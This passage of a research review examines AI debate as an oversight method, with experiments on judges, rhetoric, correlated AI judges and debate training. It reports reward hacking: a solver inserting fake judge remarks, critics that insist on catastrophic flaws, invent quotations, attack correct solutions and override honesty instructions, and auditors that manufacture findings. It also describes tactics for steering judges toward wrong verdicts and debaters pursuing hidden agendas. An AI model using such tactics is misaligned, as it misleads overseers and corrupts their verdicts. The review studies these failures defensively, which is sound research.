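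This result doesn't settle whether lies are harder to defend than to refute, because panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. On mixed panels of seven, 11% of the minority judges who were right gave way, compared with 28% of those who were wrong. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that the judges with false beliefs may have held to their instructions more firmly. The result is a reason not to fill a panel with copies of one model. It doesn't show that wrong answers are generally more persuasive, and it doesn't concern people, since every member of these panels was an AI.

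### Stronger beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. The judges were 34 Americans with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. They assessed specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant.

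Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63% to 70%, with gains of about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% in the mainstream group but rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Debate therefore had a clear advantage over consultancy for the mainstream group, but its advantage for sceptics was less than five points and could be due to chance.

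The mainstream group did badly in consultancy because a consultant defending a false answer could often talk them out of a correct one. When mainstream judges started out right and faced such a consultant, this happened in 60% of sessions, compared with 39% for sceptics. When the consultant was right and the judge started out wrong, the consultant persuaded judges in both groups about three-quarters of the time. The number of sessions is small, but the results suggest that a persuasive adviser can often mislead people when nobody argues against it, even if their general views are sound.

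Debate was better at protecting correct beliefs than at correcting mistaken ones. Among judges who were at least 70% confident at the start, those who were right abandoned their answer in 13% of debates and 27% of consultancies. Those who were wrong switched to the right answer in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, though this difference could be due to chance. Debate corrected a similar share of wrong answers in the experiment on unfamiliar science.

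The way the debate judges were chosen weakens the comparison. All 68 participants did the consultancy sessions, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful. Their accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher than in the consultancy sessions, which suggests they did not know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

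This test also used hidden evidence. The debaters could cite articles the researchers had collected for them, including misinformation supporting the false side, but the judges could not open any of these articles.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 184 claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. The judges became more accurate when a consultant was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, while debate gave steadier results. No one has yet tested whether debate would shift the views of people who doubt climate science.

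### Retrieving evidence, detecting errors and presenting a case

Debaters can be good at finding evidence, spotting mistakes or presenting a case attractively. The experiments differ in what the judge lacked, so comparing them suggests which of these skills helped her.

| Study | What the judge lacked | Skill that seems to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Time to read the story | Choosing passages |
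| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Time to read the story | None beyond choosing passages |
| Michael and colleagues | The story | Finding and using passages |
| Kenton and colleagues | A text, in three of nine tasks | Finding passages; little effect elsewhere |
| Elasky and colleagues | The ability to spot some errors | Detecting errors |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the topic | Probably supplying facts |
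| Rahman and colleagues | The sources | Probably supplying and disputing evidence |

None of these studies varied the quality of presentation while keeping the debaters' knowledge the same. Kenton and colleagues came closest when they had each debater write four responses and submit the one that looked most persuasive. This seemed to raise the debater's rating but did not make the judge noticeably more accurate. Khan and colleagues had found a benefit from a similar method, perhaps because it favoured responses with more verified quotations.

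In the COVID-19 debates, Rahman and colleagues asked two language models to identify the debaters' tactics. Both models found that the debaters presented conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the cases and rarely built rapport, told stories or appealed to empathy. The debaters might have avoided emotional tactics out of habit, so the results don't show that those tactics would have failed.

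Tailoring arguments to the judge made little difference to the judge's accuracy. Rahman and colleagues gave some AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. These judges were 78.5% accurate when the debaters knew these details and could adapt their arguments, compared with 77.3% when the debaters did not know them. Both debaters could tailor their arguments, so any advantage may have cancelled out, whereas a lone adviser with the same information would have had no opponent to offset that advantage.

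Clear presentation still matters because a judge cannot use an objection she doesn't understand. A clearer critic might have persuaded the weaker judges in the programming experiments to test its claims, but it might also have persuaded them to accept those claims untested. In that case, the verdicts would not have become more accurate, because these critics were no better than the judges at recognising a wrong solution.

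## Can rhetoric win a debate against the truth?

Rhetoric can move a judge toward either side of a debate, including the wrong one. Liu and colleagues tested this on people in October 2026 by rewriting one debater's speeches in a style meant to exploit a known bias, while keeping the facts almost the same. Judges shifted 8.6 percentage points toward that debater's side.

### Four styles in a detective story

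The debates covered four short mysteries with known solutions. In one, a hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party, and it disappears. One debater accuses Fiona Duncan, the real thief, whose pointed heels leave marks in the thick carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. For the false answer in each story, the researchers picked the innocent suspect readers of the original puzzle had most often thought guilty.

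The judges had not read the stories. Each side recounted some facts, made its accusation and then rebutted the other side, and neither could invent evidence. A language model then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts from its opening and fits everything else around them.
- **Verbosity:** it uses far more words than the argument needs.
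- **Fallacies:** it reasons badly in a way that is easy to miss, for example by offering two explanations as if there were no others.
- **Jargon:** it uses legal or technical terms that add nothing.

Each style appeared on the true side and on the false side of every story, in two versions, which made 64 debates. Four plain debates brought the total to 68. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

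Participants chose the styled side 59% of the time. If the styles had no effect, the figure would have been about 50%, because each side had them equally often. The plausible range for this shift from 50% is wide, about 3 to 14 points. The estimates for single styles ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only about 75 people judged each style, and none of the four effects was statistically significant by itself. The verbose speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not come from style alone.

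Liu and colleagues had first screened each debate with six AI models, keeping it only if at least one model moved toward the styled side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore reflect rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary padding or jargon might have a smaller effect. But training a model to win debates would select for persuasive rhetoric in a similar way for much longer, so the screening makes the experiment more relevant to training, though less typical of everyday argument.

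In the plain debates, where neither side used a special style, participants named the culprit 37 times out of 72, no better than chance. In the styled debates, they were right 52% of the time. The styles helped the culprit's accuser as often as they helped the other side, so they did not make participants less accurate on average.

### Aids that favour the truth and aids that serve either side

Some debating tactics work much better for a debater who is right. In the bridge debate, Debater B won by pointing out that the works order covered only the north end. Debater A could not produce a matching document because none existed. Similarly, a debater can produce a valid counterexample to a program only if the program is faulty.

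Both sides can use length, jargon and confident framing. These make a debater more persuasive without increasing the advantage it has when arguing the correct side, so a developer who selects debaters by win rate alone cannot tell whether it is getting better evidence or better presentation. The developer can find out by giving the same aid to the true side and the false side in turn, as Liu and colleagues did, and seeing which one gains more.

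Speaking first may be another such aid. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of order, but the same side always opened in each story, so the two stories in which the truth came first may have been easier. Experimenters can avoid this by showing each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did with their AI judges.

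Evidence can also support the wrong answer. The Colonel really did have large pockets, and one participant found the case against him more persuasive because they gave him a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet suggested. Of the people who explained their verdict on the necklace, those who relied on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, compared with 4 times out of 16 for the others. But in the story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all the stories, people who relied on physical evidence were about as likely as anyone else to side with the styled debater.

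### Errors that a debater can look for

The styles in this experiment were guesses about what might sway people. A well-practiced debater could instead learn which mistakes a particular judge tends to make. Buhl and colleagues worry more about such systematic errors than about random ones. They think moral and emotional biases will matter less when the subject is AI research, but they still expect judges to reason badly in some predictable ways.

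According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. In a recursive debate, such as the one over the number of primes, the judge rules only on the last and smallest claim, and the debaters influence which claim that is.

Suppose a judge is wrong about one in a hundred randomly chosen claims. Suppose also that a dishonest debater has a hundred ways to break up its false case, each with an independent 1% chance of ending on a claim she misjudges. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Her average accuracy is a poor guide to how she will do against an opponent who can search for the claims she gets wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore want researchers to test debate on the worst claims a debater could steer it to.

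One response is to change the rules of the debate. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block types of claim on which people are reliably wrong, which requires knowing what those types are. The essay *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes only that the judge errs on a small share of questions, and does not require knowing which ones. Its procedure lets Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, alter some of the human answers. If Alice's argument survives, a few real errors should not overturn it. The drawback, as with the stability conditions in the earlier proofs, is that a true claim may fail if it rests on one delicate judgement.

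The other response is to use more judges. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict will be right 90% of the time. But if a debater finds an argument that exploits a bias they all share, and each judge's chance of being right falls to 40%, the majority will be right only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. This is why Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose diverse juries, because an argument that fools one kind of judge may not fool another.

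AI judges are less diverse than they look. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how closely their errors go together, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. On one benchmark, copies of Qwen3 models scored 0.94 to 0.97, and copies of a stronger model, MiniMax, about 0.7. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

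effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes, because the judges' errors were correlated. Nine copies of Qwen3 counted as barely more than one independent judge, and nine copies of MiniMax as about 1.4. Mixing models from different developers did not make the errors independent either, and established ways of combining the votes could not recover the loss.

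Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges on actual debates. Mixed panels of seven models went from 58% to 64% correct after discussing a debate, while panels made of one model fell from 51% to 48%, which may be chance. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. The mixed panels' instructions also included varied personas, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models. Human judges did better when they voted in threes, but nobody in those debates was looking for a mistake that all three shared. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters fixed answers to argue, which they acknowledge tests the average case and not the worst one.

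### A correct verdict with something else attached

A judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. In an example from Holland and colleagues (September 2026), a debater has to establish that a bridge is unsafe, but also tries to convince the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

In the council's debate, Debater B could win with the inspection report and the works order alone, or could add a series of accurate remarks about how late the repairs were and still win. Those remarks would suggest that the maintenance contractor is to blame. Debater A has little reason to object, because the debaters compete only over the question being debated, and blaming the contractor does not affect who wins. If the real cause was a faulty batch of bearings, the officer would be right to keep the buses off the bridge but might then dismiss the wrong firm.

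Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical version of debate where one side states a probability for each step of a calculation and the other side can challenge bad estimates. Honest estimates are never exact, so the challenger has to tolerate small errors. A debater can use that tolerance by shifting every estimate slightly in a direction that depends on something hidden. The challenger catches large shifts, but small ones hardly change the debater's chance of winning and add up to a clear signal over many rounds.

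A partial remedy is to let the challenger object to a pattern as well as to a single step. Averaging over 100 rounds reveals tilts about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. But the judge has more to check, and smaller tilts still go undetected.

The proof measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden matter, which is different from what a person ends up believing. It establishes that a debater could pursue a second agenda while the debate still reaches a correct verdict. It doesn't show that any model has such an agenda, or that readers would fall for it. Still, if the danger is real, a rule against florid language would not remove it, because the debater needs only to choose among true statements.

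### Debaters who outgrow the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well debate would work as AI systems become more capable than their judges. They had models of different abilities play four games in which one player tries to get past an overseer. In the debate game, the judge wins by picking the right answer. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers users prefer.

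On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at beating the judge. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth neither the judge's nor the debater's ability mattered much. Engels and colleagues called the result promising because it suggests that a specialised judge might cope with very persuasive debaters.

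The flat line may only show that the extra ability helped both sides equally, since the same model argued both sides and the advocate for the truth became more capable whenever the liar did. In the short-story experiments, judges did become more accurate as debaters improved, but with the help of hidden evidence and verified quotations.

Engels and colleagues then used their fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed with a gap of 400 rating points between the overseer and the system it oversees. They allowed for a chain of intermediate overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger model, and chose the best number of steps. Debate succeeded 51.7% of the time, and the other three games between 9% and 14%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a judge who guesses is right half the time in debate, while a guesser almost never wins the other games. Debate's estimated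 success rate is barely above chance, so by this estimate it has almost no value at that gap.

This is an extrapolation from simple games and early-2025 models, and I would not treat 400 points as a limit.

 The estimate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, when two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2019 suggestion by Irving and Askell that debate helps only judges who already meet some minimum standard of ability. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra turn of rebuttal can partly make up for a weaker judge.

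Having an opponent at least seems to stop the judge from getting worse. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a fixed judge became less accurate as a single adviser grew more capable, but stayed about as accurate with two debaters. Debate barely beat the much simpler method of combining the same judge's opinions of many random parts of the image. The opponent seems to have done more to prevent a loss of accuracy than to help the judge find the truth.

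### Can the opponent expose the trick?

Debate's main defence against rhetoric is that the other debater should point out bad reasoning, but Liu and colleagues' experiment didn't test that defence against the styles they studied. When they rewrote one side's speeches, they kept the other side's exactly as they were in the plain debate. If the rewritten side claimed that only two explanations were possible, the other side couldn't respond by mentioning a third. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that goes unanswered.

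To make that defence work, Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other side exposes it, even if the exposed point does not settle the question. For judges who let one moving point outweigh an exposed flaw, they proposed making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that the opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has claimed too much confidence in it.

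Dishonest debaters still misled some judges when Michael and colleagues let skilled human debaters reply freely to each other. Appealing to the judge's false intuition contributed to 29% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 24% in consultancies, although debates produced fewer wrong verdicts overall. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater could have made better use of the evidence.

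Judges may be able to protect themselves from rhetoric to some extent. In Liu and colleagues' styled debates, 2 out of 8 people who based their verdict on an inconsistency chose the styled side, compared with 63% of everyone else who gave reasons. But all of these explanations came from the easiest story, in which a mother says her son left his lunch on the kitchen counter and the lunch turns up in his school locker. Eight people are also too few to base judge training on.

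Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had the biased style. Those participants sided with it less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were asked about style only after giving their verdict, and people may simply call the side they rejected biased. They were also no better than the others at naming the culprit, and marking a debater down for its style helps only when that debater is wrong.

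A developer might instead keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure about, but this filter is useful only if the developer has checked that confident verdicts are more often right on the kind of question at hand. It would have worked for the people Carro and colleagues tested, whose more confident answers were more often right. It would have failed in the detective debates, where participants who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident people were slightly more likely to have followed the styled side. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, likewise found that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

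### How large a lead the truth needs

Irving and colleagues hypothesized that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The size of the honest debater's advantage varies by setting and determines how much harm rhetoric can do. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, a style multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.44, equivalent to 64 Elo points. The table applies that figure to three groups of judges, assuming that only the debater with the false answer uses the style.

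| Judges | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if only the false side has the style |
|---|---|---|
| People, short stories (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, short stories (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 69% |
| People, plain detective debates (Liu and colleagues) | 51% | 42% |

Nobody has tested whether the effect would carry over to the short stories, so the first two rows are only illustrations. They suggest that when the true answer has a large lead, rhetoric of this strength reduces it by a few points, and that the lead comes mostly from evidence the judge can check. When the evidence doesn't settle the question, the true answer may have no lead.

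The mysteries are an extreme case because their writers meant to mislead the reader. But a research plan or a policy forecast may resemble them more than it resembles a short story in which one quotation settles the answer. The figure of 1.44 also comes from styles that a model produced on request, with light screening. Repeated training against one judge could find more persuasive styles. The honest debater could adopt the same styles, which would return the odds to their original level but give the judge more to read.

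## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Training models to win debates is likely to produce more rhetoric than only picking the best of several arguments, because training keeps rewarding whatever persuades the judge. Only a few groups have trained debaters on a judge's verdicts, and their most encouraging results depended on strict limits on how much the critic could write.

### Picking an argument and training a debater

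Khan and colleagues had a model write 16 arguments and chose one, which did not change the model. If one argument in a thousand contains a trick that always fools the judge, the trick will turn up among the 16 in about 1.6% of debates, however often it has won before. In reinforcement learning, each win with the trick makes the model more likely to use it again, until it may do so almost every time.

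Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how such tricks take over. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge's approval as its only reward. Some judges accepted answers that contained no mathematics. The model rarely wrote such answers by itself, so the researchers first planted several kinds in its training data. They then multiplied how often the model wrote each kind by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where a trick took over, the first to do so was the one with the highest product, and it needed only a few hundred rewards. No trick took over on easy problems. On hard problems, which are the ones developers would want debate for, a meaningless answer was often the only answer that earned a reward, so training reinforced it strongly.

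A trick that works on one question may work on many others. Arcadia Alignment notes that best-of-N cannot reveal this because it only chooses among answers to a single question. Kenton and colleagues found signs that tricks do carry over in August 2026, when they trained models on only a fifth of their mathematics problems. This made a model rewarded for correct answers do much worse on new problems, but the drop was smaller for a model rewarded for convincing a judge. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

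### Debaters trained on short stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael used the same kind of short-story questions as Khan and colleagues, with the story hidden from the judge. They trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, starting with transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4 to teach it the format.

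The model then debated copies of itself. At each of its turns, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. The judge's confidence at the end showed which speech had worked better, and training made the model more likely to write speeches like that one. The researchers ran two rounds of this training, each adding about 7,500 comparisons. They never used the correct answers as a reward.

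The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had adjusted to match human verdicts. Without that adjustment, it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although half of the consultants were wrong.

Training raised the debater's estimated win rate against the other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. When the researchers trained a consultant the same way, the judge believed it about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

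After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted less, though this varied a great deal, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers also tested both models with GPT-4o, a judge neither had trained against. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned to exploit quirks of the original judge.

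An opponent seems to have helped mainly by giving the judge a second case to compare. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant. This rose to 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, and to 75% when it read both consultants together. In debates, where each side could also reply to the other, it was right 77% of the time. The judge was just as accurate in debates without replies, so Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation mattered.

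### Mathematics under a weaker judge

The DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues is a harder test because nothing was hidden from the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge can solve about two-thirds of these problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. A company might create a similar gap by using its previous model to supervise the next one.

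The researchers compared three kinds of training. In the one-sided baseline, the model solved a problem and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In debate, the model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The third kind used no judge and rewarded answers that matched an answer key, to show roughly how much improvement was possible. In the other two, the researchers used the key only to measure progress.

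They defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts track the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves and FN the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it approves and TN the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. These invented figures show how a model's reward can rise while the judge gets worse:

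| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions approved | 60 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions approved | 8 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Judge's MCC | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The model solves 70 of 100 problems in both columns. It gets a higher reward in the second only because the judge now approves nearly everything.

Similarly, in the one-sided baseline, the model's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC kept falling. The share of problems the model solved rose to a peak and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the share solved stayed near its peak. The figures below are for problems the model had not trained on.

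| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the answer key, or about 45%. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this gain, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because it treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The answer-key figure is also uncertain because it comes from a single run.

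The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key would see the reward rising and keep training the baseline while the model got worse. With an answer key, the developer could stop at the baseline's peak and lose only two points. However, debate took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and partly because half of each batch went to the critic.

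### What the solver and the critic learned

In the baseline, which had no critic, the model learned to add fake remarks from the judge or a critic to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that a problem was faulty. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

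With a critic present, the solver did not develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem. The critic learned two main approaches. One was to point out steps the solver really had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. The other was to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, which rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

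The researchers had told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm solutions that were correct. Early in training it often did, but by the end it hardly ever conceded. In another version, they told the critic to make the strongest case it could against every solution, and it ended up behaving the same way. The reward had overridden the instruction, so developers who rely on instructions to keep a debater honest risk the same result.

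The reward could also override bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, training restored its peak accuracy to about the usual level, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. As they acknowledge, this is a mild test of misalignment, because a goal acquired in training may be harder to override than an instruction.

Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer. They accept that the critic may lie because, although one model plays both solver and critic, they keep only the solver's first answer at deployment. In the transcripts, however, they found that the critic used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

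In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. When they rewarded it for telling correct solutions from wrong ones, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. So a critic can recognise a wrong answer and still have trouble convincing the judge, which supports the claim that knowledge alone isn't enough. But Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, in which case a better judge might help more than a more persuasive critic.

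### Why the critic needed a word limit

In all the runs that produced these debate results, the critic could write only a short reply. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, the solver gets hardly more reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one, so it learns little from training.

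The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words in different runs, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The length of the critic's private reasoning was not limited. All three limits restored the balance and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy held up.

The critique needs a length limit partly because the critic has an advantage in this format. It sees the solution before writing, while the solver has to write something that will withstand any attack the critic chooses. Shortening the critique offsets that advantage but also removes explanation the judge might need. Debater B can explain in one sentence that the works order covers only one end of the bridge. But if the error were in the engineers' model of metal fatigue, a council officer might need several pages of explanation,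 and a critic limited to 150 words could lose despite being right.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Their solution limits one means of persuasion without reducing the critic's ability to find errors. That is closer to shaping than to suppression, although developers cannot tell padding from careful explanation by counting words.

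Letting the solver reply is another way to restore balance. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the solver had misread the question. When the solver was allowed to reply, it answered in capitals and made accusations of its own. Neither side behaved better, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and its verdicts were more reliable.

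Other researchers have changed what the critic is rewarded for. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one claim that is probably wrong, for example in a biography, and an external checker tests it. The critic gains nothing from length or emphasis, but the method works only where something can check the claim. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) covers writing that can't be checked this way. It rewards a critic when its criticism identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it, and the text improves in that respect. A judge still has to decide whether all three happened, so a critic could in principle learn to fool that judge too.

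The same problem occurs outside debate. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under their first rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and including models without hidden bad behaviour kept false alarms rare. Comparison doesn't always help, though. When Kenton and colleagues had their mathematics judge choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline.

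### A critic that attacked correct solutions

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critic learned to exploit the judge. They trained Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems, mostly with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. The solver became more accurate, and under that weak judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. But the judge also rejected more and more *correct* solutions.

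The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In a longer version of the debate, it first said the solution appeared correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blamed the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. They suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic whenever the solver shows that an objection is unfounded. Their published curves come from one random seed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

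The solver improved even though the judge got worse, which is possible as long as the judge still rewards correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge approves only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It makes many errors, but a correct solution is still three times as likely to earn the reward. In the DeepMind runs without word limits, the critic won so consistently that this difference may have almost disappeared.

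Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems it trained on, and the judge could already assess most of its solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model was more capable and had harder problems, so both the solver and the critic still had something to learn. The researchers also updated all of the DeepMind model's parameters.

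This explanation is plausible, because a critic facing mostly correct solutions will rarely win by honest criticism. But it can't be complete, because DeepMind's critic also came to dominate when there was no limit on how much it could write. The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest, since both found that a solver can improve while its critic picks up bad habits. The DeepMind researchers also found a way to stop those habits from ruining the judge.

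Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, an ordinary critic was about as useful as an optimised one. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the solver and critic must train together. Both findings could be right. A solver that picks the best of ten drafts has little chance to learn which errors a fixed critic misses, while one that trains for many steps can learn them thoroughly.

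### Learning what the judge will accept

Most of the theory behind debate describes ideal debaters who know what the judge will accept, but a model in training has to learn this from verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a learning problem in which the debaters see the judge's verdict on each question but never the true answer.

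They proved that a few wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes. For any number *d* greater than 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge is wrong *k* times. With *d* = 10, twenty wrong verdicts could mean something like 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add close to *k* mistakes once *k* is large. The result shows that a low error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the model, but it concerns the worst case, and nobody knows how close real training comes to that.

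Lechner and colleagues also found problems that two cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but two opposing debaters can never learn. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts they will learn the most from, whereas opponents choose the arguments most likely to win. This is a drawback of making debate a contest, but cooperation works only if both debaters want the right answer, and developers use debate because they can't assume that.

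Debate training has also clearly failed in one experiment. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used short-story questions to train models in prover–estimator debate, in which one side gives probabilities for the other side's claims. Either the provers learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, or the two models settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou argue that lack of scale is not the only cause and that ordinary training does not reliably find the strategies the theory predicts. However, their models had only about a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

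### Questions without an answer key

The DeepMind researchers could see when the judge was going wrong because the mathematics problems had known answers. Suppose instead that the council must decide whether to close the bridge for a year of repairs, which would leave one village an hour from the nearest hospital. Two debaters could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. There would be no answer key, so nobody could calculate the judge's MCC or notice that the judge had begun to favor the more moving speech.

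The word limits raise the same difficulty. The researchers knew that limits of up to 150 words worked because they could check the solver's accuracy. A developer training a model on policy questions could use the limit from mathematics, but an honest policy argument may need more words, and the judge may have weaknesses other than a bias toward length. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to separate sound reasoning from flattering or merely plausible arguments when there is no objective answer.

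In one respect, testing debate on mathematics may have made it look less useful than it is. The judge had to rule on the final answer alone, and a solution with a bad step can still reach the right one. So even after the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. In theory, one exposed flaw should settle a debate. That might happen more often if judges ruled on the quality of the reasoning, as they would with a research plan or a policy report.

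Kenton and colleagues propose testing debate on such tasks by training a smaller model and judge, with a more powerful AI model's answers standing in for the truth. This would show whether debate brings the smaller model's answers closer to the stronger model's, but the stronger model could share the judge's biases. They expect AI judges to provide much of the reward in future training, while people design the rules and audit the results. Those auditors would have to spot persuasive wrong answers without an answer key. They could not rely on the AI judges to have caught them, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped weaker AI judges much less reliably than it helped people.

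## Would limits on persuasion weaken debate?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether limits on persuasion weaken debate. To do so, researchers could train a second version of a capable model to be less persuasive without making it worse at reading or spotting errors. They would then have each version debate a copy of itself and compare how accurately judges decide. They would also need uneven matches, in which the less persuasive version defends the true answer against the more persuasive one. The training would be the hard part, since a model that becomes less persuasive may also become worse at finding the decisive fact.

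The closest evidence on this question comes from experiments that restricted what debaters could write. An AI judge did better on the short stories when debaters could only quote from them, and word limits fixed DeepMind's failing training runs. Neither restriction reduced the debaters' skill. But researchers have also unintentionally tested debaters that were reluctant to argue for one side, because ordinary training had taught the models to be honest.

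### Debaters that gave up

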